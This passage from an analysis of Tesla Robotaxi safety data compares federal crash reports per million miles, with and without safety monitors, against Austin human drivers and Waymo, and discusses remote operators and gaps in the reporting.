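Most of the crashes were minor or caused by someone else. A pedicab clipped the mirror of a stopped Robotaxi, a dog ran into a moving one and then ran off, and several drivers rolled into the back of Robotaxis waiting at lights. Electrek, which had publicized the high crash rate, acknowledged that most of the crashes were not the fault of Tesla's system.

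On a rough reading of the 14, an ordinary driver might well have called the police about three:

- a car hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour, causing a minor injury
- an SUV hit a Robotaxi from behind, and Tesla's employee on board later sought medical care
- a city bus scraped along the side of a stopped car.

Two more crashes are borderline, both involving a mirror that struck a parked truck or trailer. Leaving them out gives three crashes, or 3.8 per million miles, and counting them gives five, or 6.3 per million miles. Those rates are 1.1 to 1.8 times the human rate in Austin, and allowing for chance widens the range to between about a fifth of the human rate and four times it. The data are therefore consistent with a service that was safer than local drivers or one that was much more dangerous.

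Some of the crashes do suggest that the system had trouble detecting small or unusual obstacles, especially in reverse, as Electrek concludes. In 6 of the 17 narratives, the car hit a fixed object such as a curb, chain or barricade. In the larger IIHS sample of automated vehicles, only 8 percent of incidents involved a single vehicle of any kind. Electrek's conclusion is reasonable even though the newer reporting rule exaggerates this contrast by dropping light bumps by other drivers but keeping single-vehicle crashes.

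### The driverless record

The early record partly reflects the safety monitors' performance, since one was in every car that crashed. Tesla began removing them on January 22, 2026. In July it announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

The word "notable" has no agreed definition. Motorhead's tally of federal reports shows three driverless crashes a month from May to July. Even with no crashes, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 7.9 crashes per million miles (3 ÷ 0.38), more than twice the human rate in Austin.

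By the end of September, the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles and Tesla had reported 24 driverless crashes, or 12 per million miles. Motorhead describes a surge, because the monthly count went from three to nine in August and six in September. The mileage points the other way:

| | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| To about July 22 | 6 to 9 | 0.38 million | 16 to 24 |
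| From then to the end of September | 15 to 18 | About 1.6 million | 9 to 11 |

The ranges allow for not knowing how many of July's three crashes happened after the announcement. The rate seems to have fallen as the fleet grew, though it may not have fallen this much, because the data for the latest months could be incomplete. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

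Reports can also change after filing. According to Gioino, Tesla first listed the crash that sent its employee for medical care as "property damage only".

### Waymo and Tesla in Austin

The claims so far compare Tesla with people. Austin offers the best chance to compare it with Waymo.

Jang's insurance-pricing paper implies that Waymo had about 74 federal crash reports in Austin between June 2025 and April 2026, but the paper's mileage estimate of 7.3 million is much too low. Waymo had driven 6.34 million miles in Austin by September 2025, according to Gioino, and reports a total of 21.06 million by June 2026, so it drove 14.7 million in the nine months between. Even if its monthly mileage doubled over that time, it would have driven more than 10 million of those miles by the end of April, not counting the summer of 2025. The table uses 12 million for the whole period from June 2025 to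 April 2026.

| | Waymo | Tesla with safety monitors | Tesla without anyone driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Austin | Austin | Austin and other cities |
| Period | June 2025 to April 2026 | July 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Late January to September 2026 |
| Federal crash reports | About 74 | 14 | 24 |
| Miles | About 12 million | 0.8 million, paid miles only | Nearly 2 million |
| **Reports per million miles** | **About 6** | **17.5** | **12** |
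| 95% interval, from chance alone | 4.8–7.7 | 9.6–29 | 7.7–18 |

Tesla's reported crash rate is about 2.8 times Waymo's with monitors and 1.9 times without them. Adding one empty mile for every two paid ones to Tesla's mileage would lower the first ratio to 1.9. Using the paper's figure of 7.3 million miles for Waymo, the ratios would be 1.7 and 1.2. Tesla reports more crashes per mile in all of these estimates, but the size of the gap depends mostly on mileage that neither company has published in the form needed.

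The comparison also doesn't match the streets or hours driven. Tesla's driverless record includes other cities. Tesla also imposed an 11 p.m. curfew on its driverless Cybercabs in Austin for a time, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). That would have kept them off the road during the hours when human crash rates are highest.

Injuries are a more serious outcome than a scraped mirror, and both companies report them in the same field of the federal form.

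| | Injury crashes | Per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo in Austin, to June 2026 | 11 | 0.52 | 0.26–0.93 |
| Tesla with monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.3–9.0 |
| Tesla without anyone driving, to September 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01–2.8 |

A fleet with Waymo's rate would have two or more injury crashes in 800,000 miles about 7 percent of the time, so the second row doesn't establish that Tesla's rate is higher. The third row is favorable to Tesla because its whole interval is below Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, 3.25, but one more injury would raise the upper end to 3.6, above the benchmark. That additional injury may already have happened. Motorhead counts one driverless crash with an injury, while Loynds describes a Cybercab crash in Austin that led to a hospital visit but doesn't say whether the car had a supervisor.

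A reported injury doesn't always involve a collision either. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September report from Dallas in which a Robotaxi drove over a pothole at 29 miles per hour and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. Police data would rarely include a similar incident involving a human driver.

### Monitors and remote drivers

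Tesla has not published how often its safety monitors intervened, so nobody outside the company can tell how many crashes they prevented. The crash rate has been lower since Tesla removed the monitors, but the software was newer by then and Tesla chose when and where to run cars without them, so the lower rate doesn't show that the monitors were useless.

Motorhead also found five crashes in which a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely, usually because it had stopped and could not proceed. One was the collision with the metal fence. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five. In two of them, it did not list the remote operator in the form's driver field, so an evaluator who relied on that field would attribute those two crashes to the software.

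Remote staff at other companies typically advise the software without driving the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Motorhead found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox.

Loynds notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That has to be true, because takeovers without a collision wouldn't appear in crash reports. Judging the remote drivers would require the total number of takeovers and the miles driven in them. The five crashes count against Tesla for a passenger choosing a service, even though a comparison of the software should exclude them.

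If Tesla published its monthly driverless mileage in Austin, an evaluator could take both companies' reports for the same months, classify the narratives without knowing which company wrote them, and compare the rates. Even then, if Tesla's true injury rate were three times Waymo's, the evaluator would need roughly 10 million driverless Tesla miles in Austin to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If it were twice Waymo's, no number of Tesla miles would give that chance until Waymo also had more than its present 11 injury crashes.
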